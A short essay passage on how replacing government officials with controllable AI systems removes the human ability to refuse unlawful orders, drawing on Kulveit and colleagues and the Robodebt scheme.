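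An AI reader lacks an independent position from which to refuse. Kulveit and colleagues point out that governments will find AI attractive partly because systems under proper control do not take bribes or challenge authority out of personal conviction. But replacing officials with such systems also removes the people who would refuse to carry out an order. Developers can train a model to decline unlawful instructions, but the institution using it can often change the instructions or choose another model.

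It is easy to exaggerate how often human refusal has worked. Two officials who thought the plan for Robodebt was laughable or terrible did not tell the department proposing it. Refusal probably matters most where a government needs many people to use force, and much less in an office where managers can replace one reluctant employee. But one long-serving employee told a journalist that Robodebt was producing incorrect debts. An AI reader could record the same objection in thousands of files, but the objection would have no effect until somebody with the authority to change the rule read it.
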